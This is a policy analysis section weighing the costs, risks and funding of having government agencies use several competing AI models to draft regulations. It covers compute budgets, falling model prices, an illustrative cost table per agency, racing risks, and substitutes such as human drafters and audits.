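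The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and generating training data.

By 2026 the sums were much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, and puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave a forecast of nearly $700 billion in capital spending that year by the largest cloud companies. By October, the plans Fortune reported for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone totalled as much as $740 billion. Epoch AI counted only five developers at the frontier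 of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money may not be the immediate limit for the leading developers. But small developers can't borrow on the same terms, and they compete for the same scarce chips. Axios noted that even record spending wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand.

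Governments can also cut off the supply of chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That month The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight, so a delay would also affect agencies and developers elsewhere that build on them.

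### Pressure the other way

Matching the performance of past frontier systems is getting much cheaper, even as the frontier itself gets more expensive. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

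Agencies may not see these savings in their bills. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices had roughly halved in a year, but that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models reason at greater length, and the extra text they use per task cancelled out the lower price per word. An agency satisfied with last year's quality can therefore get it for far less, while one that always moves to the newest reasoning model may pay as much as before.

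These figures cover the cost of running models. Building one also gets easier for companies that follow the leaders. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. South Korea's Motif reportedly spent only about $15 million on computing to build a strong open model. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months.

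If a rival system lags the leader by some months, this should matter little for most drafting, because the official's gain can depend on the rival's quality rather than the leader's. Suppose the leader's quality rises from 10 to 15 to 20 over two years, and a rival with the same ideal as the official stays a year behind. The official's gain then rises from 5 to 10 to 15. The falling cost of a given capability therefore probably matters more to drafting than the rising cost of building the most advanced systems.

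However, a rule that depends on difficult technical analysis may need the newest model, and an older model may miss a flaw that a newer one has hidden well. The cheapest way to keep up with a leading model is to train on its outputs, which can pass on its leanings, so cheap followers could keep the number of drafters high while making their drafts more alike. An American agency under orders to prefer American AI may also be unable to use the Chinese models that are closest behind the leaders.

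### What would it cost one agency?

An agency can work out its own costs from a few assumptions. The figures here are illustrative, and only the developer's budget draws on published estimates. Suppose that:

- the agency writes 20 important rules a year and already uses one AI drafter
- running a model costs $200 per draft, including research and revisions
- integrating, reviewing and retesting each extra model costs $150,000 a year
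- each extra draft takes staff 100 hours to read, check and compare, at $100 an hour
- officials wrongly pick a weaker draft for 10% of rules when they have two drafts and 15% when they have three, and each mistake costs the public $100,000
- a modest independent developer costs $60 million a year, which 200 agencies share equally.

The developer's budget is based on Motif's $15 million. In an older study of leading models, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs. Adding staff costs in that proportion raises Motif's figure to between $21 million and $29 million, so $60 million would roughly cover two such models a year.

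| Extra cost per year | A second existing model | A second and third existing model | A second model built for the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Integration and security review | $150,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Staff time to compare drafts | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Wrongly choosing a weaker draft | $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Share in an independent developer | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
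| **Total** | **$554,000** | **$1,008,000** | **$854,000** |

With existing models, people's time and mistakes are the main costs. Running the second model accounts for less than 1% of the total cost, so even a 13-fold fall in its price would save the agency almost nothing. If each draft needed a large team of AI agents and cost $10,000, running the model would cost as much as comparing the drafts. An agency that writes fewer than 15 important rules a year would spend more on security review than on staff time.

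The cost of wrong choices is the least certain. At $1 million per mistake, it would rise to $2 million a year, more than all the other costs combined. An agency whose mistakes are that expensive should spend more on helping officials choose well before it buys a third model.

Using a second existing model costs $27,700 per rule in this example. That is about 0.03% of the $100 million annual effect that makes a federal rule major, so even a tiny improvement to such a rule would cover the cost of the second draft. Competition could plausibly produce that improvement on contested rules. On routine rules, the drafts would be much the same, so the agency would pay staff to compare them without any benefit.

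The answer is different if a new model has to be built, because the cost to each agency then depends on how many share it. The developer adds $300,000 to each agency's bill if 200 share the cost, but $6 million, more than 90% of the total bill, if only 10 do. Even 200 agencies could not afford a new developer at the frontier. If it spent $10 billion a year, an amount Anthropic spends on computing in about three months, each agency would owe $50 million a year.

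An agency could lower some of these costs by using a cheaper model as the rival. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the flagships' capability at a sixth of the cost. By the table's figures, this would save at most a few thousand dollars a year. Price should therefore hardly affect which rival an agency picks, and the agency would do better to pay for a model that leans differently from its first drafter.

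### Would spreading resources lower quality?

If several developers share the computing power that one could have used, each will build a weaker model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind leading models doubles every 5.2 months, so splitting one developer's budget equally between two would put each roughly five months behind, and splitting it between five would put each roughly a year behind. Separate developers would also waste some of the money by repeating many of the same experiments. They could avoid this by sharing their results, but then their models would probably become more alike.

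This is a serious objection to breaking up a leading developer, but competitive drafting doesn't require that. Anthropic currently spends on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and the $60 million developer in the table would cost about 0.15% of that. Even if the whole $60 million came out of Anthropic's budget, its next model would be less than a day late. And most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI.

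### Would more developers intensify racing?

A developer that fears being overtaken has less time for safety testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams can move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, extra teams increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More developers also create more opportunities for accidents. If each frontier developer had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident every year, the annual chance of at least one would be about 6% with three developers and 11% with six.

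The objection is strong enough to rule out subsidising a new frontier developer just to get more varied drafts, because the gain for officials would be modest and an accident could affect everyone. The objection applies much less to a developer that stays a year behind and doesn't try to catch up, since it gives the leaders little reason to hurry.

But such a developer may not stay behind. South Korea's government is already planning a frontier programme alongside its sovereign-model contest. Politicians who have paid for a national model will probably object if it is a year out of date. A funder could write the limit into the developer's mandate, for example by capping its computing budget and judging it on how useful its drafts are rather than its rank on international leaderboards.

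Commercial demand creates some of the same pressure without any subsidy. If agencies buy from several frontier companies, each has one more market to compete for. But government drafting is a small part of those companies' business, so this demand probably adds little to a race that would happen anyway.

### Cheaper substitutes

Prompting one model for varied drafts costs almost nothing, but the drafts may all share the model's bias. Human drafting staff and audits can do more to address that bias.

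Human staff can write the rival drafts. If each draft takes 1,000 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $100,000, and rival drafts for all 20 rules would cost $2 million a year. That is much more than a second AI model would cost, but the agency could have staff draft only the five most contested rules, for $500,000. Officials who have written rules are also better at judging AI drafts, and they can keep working if a supplier withdraws.

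Human staff may still write better drafts than a model. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of the six models it tested on real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for employees. Those tasks came from a research group, so models may do better or worse at drafting regulations. Human drafts are also less independent if the staff rely on the agency's AI model for research.

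An audit can look for slant across many drafts at once. Suppose specialists spend 1,500 hours a year examining one model's drafts, at a cost of $150,000. If a tenth of the drafts are slanted, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Hedden and Raghavan note that relying on one algorithm may make discrimination and similar problems easier to detect, because the outcomes depend directly on that algorithm. When several algorithms are used, the outcomes can depend on a complicated mixture of them.

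But an audit doesn't give the official another draft. An auditor may find that a model's inspection intervals are too short, while nobody notices that it never proposes sensors. The agency also needs some way to make the company fix what the auditor finds, and it can't easily threaten to leave if the company has no rival.

An agency with little money could start by auditing its drafting model to find the subjects where the model's drafts lean furthest from what officials want. It could then pay for a second existing model on those subjects only, and have its own staff draft the few rules where both models lean the same way.

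### Who would pay?

An agency should pay for the staff time it spends comparing drafts, since it gets most of the benefit and can decide which rules are worth the effort. A security review, by contrast, can serve many agencies. If a central body reviewed each model once for all of them, each agency would save most of the $150,000 in the table and would find a second model much more attractive.

An independent developer needs central funding even more. Suppose having one is worth $500,000 a year to each of 200 agencies. The total benefit is $100 million, well above the $60 million cost, but an agency that refuses to contribute still gets its $500,000 benefit if the others pay, so voluntary contributions would probably fall short. A government could pay from its general budget or put a levy on its AI contracts. If it spent $3 billion a year on AI, a 2% levy would cover the cost. Vendors would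 pass some of the levy on through higher prices, so the agencies that use AI most would pay most, which seems fair.

Small countries could share a developer. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) argues that most countries do better by investing where they have an advantage and relying on trusted partners for the rest than by building everything themselves. Ten countries could each pay $6 million toward one base model and do their own post-training, although any gaps in that model would affect all ten. No single government could end the project by cutting its budget, but agreeing on the graders and data would take longer.

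None of this spending is urgent while several commercial developers with different leanings compete for agencies' work. A government can use their models now and pay for a new developer only if suppliers leave or their drafts become too alike. Waiting is less risky than it was with fighter engines, because a modest model takes far less time and money to develop than an engine. The government would still need enough chips and people who know how to train a model, and it might not find either quickly after a supplier has left.
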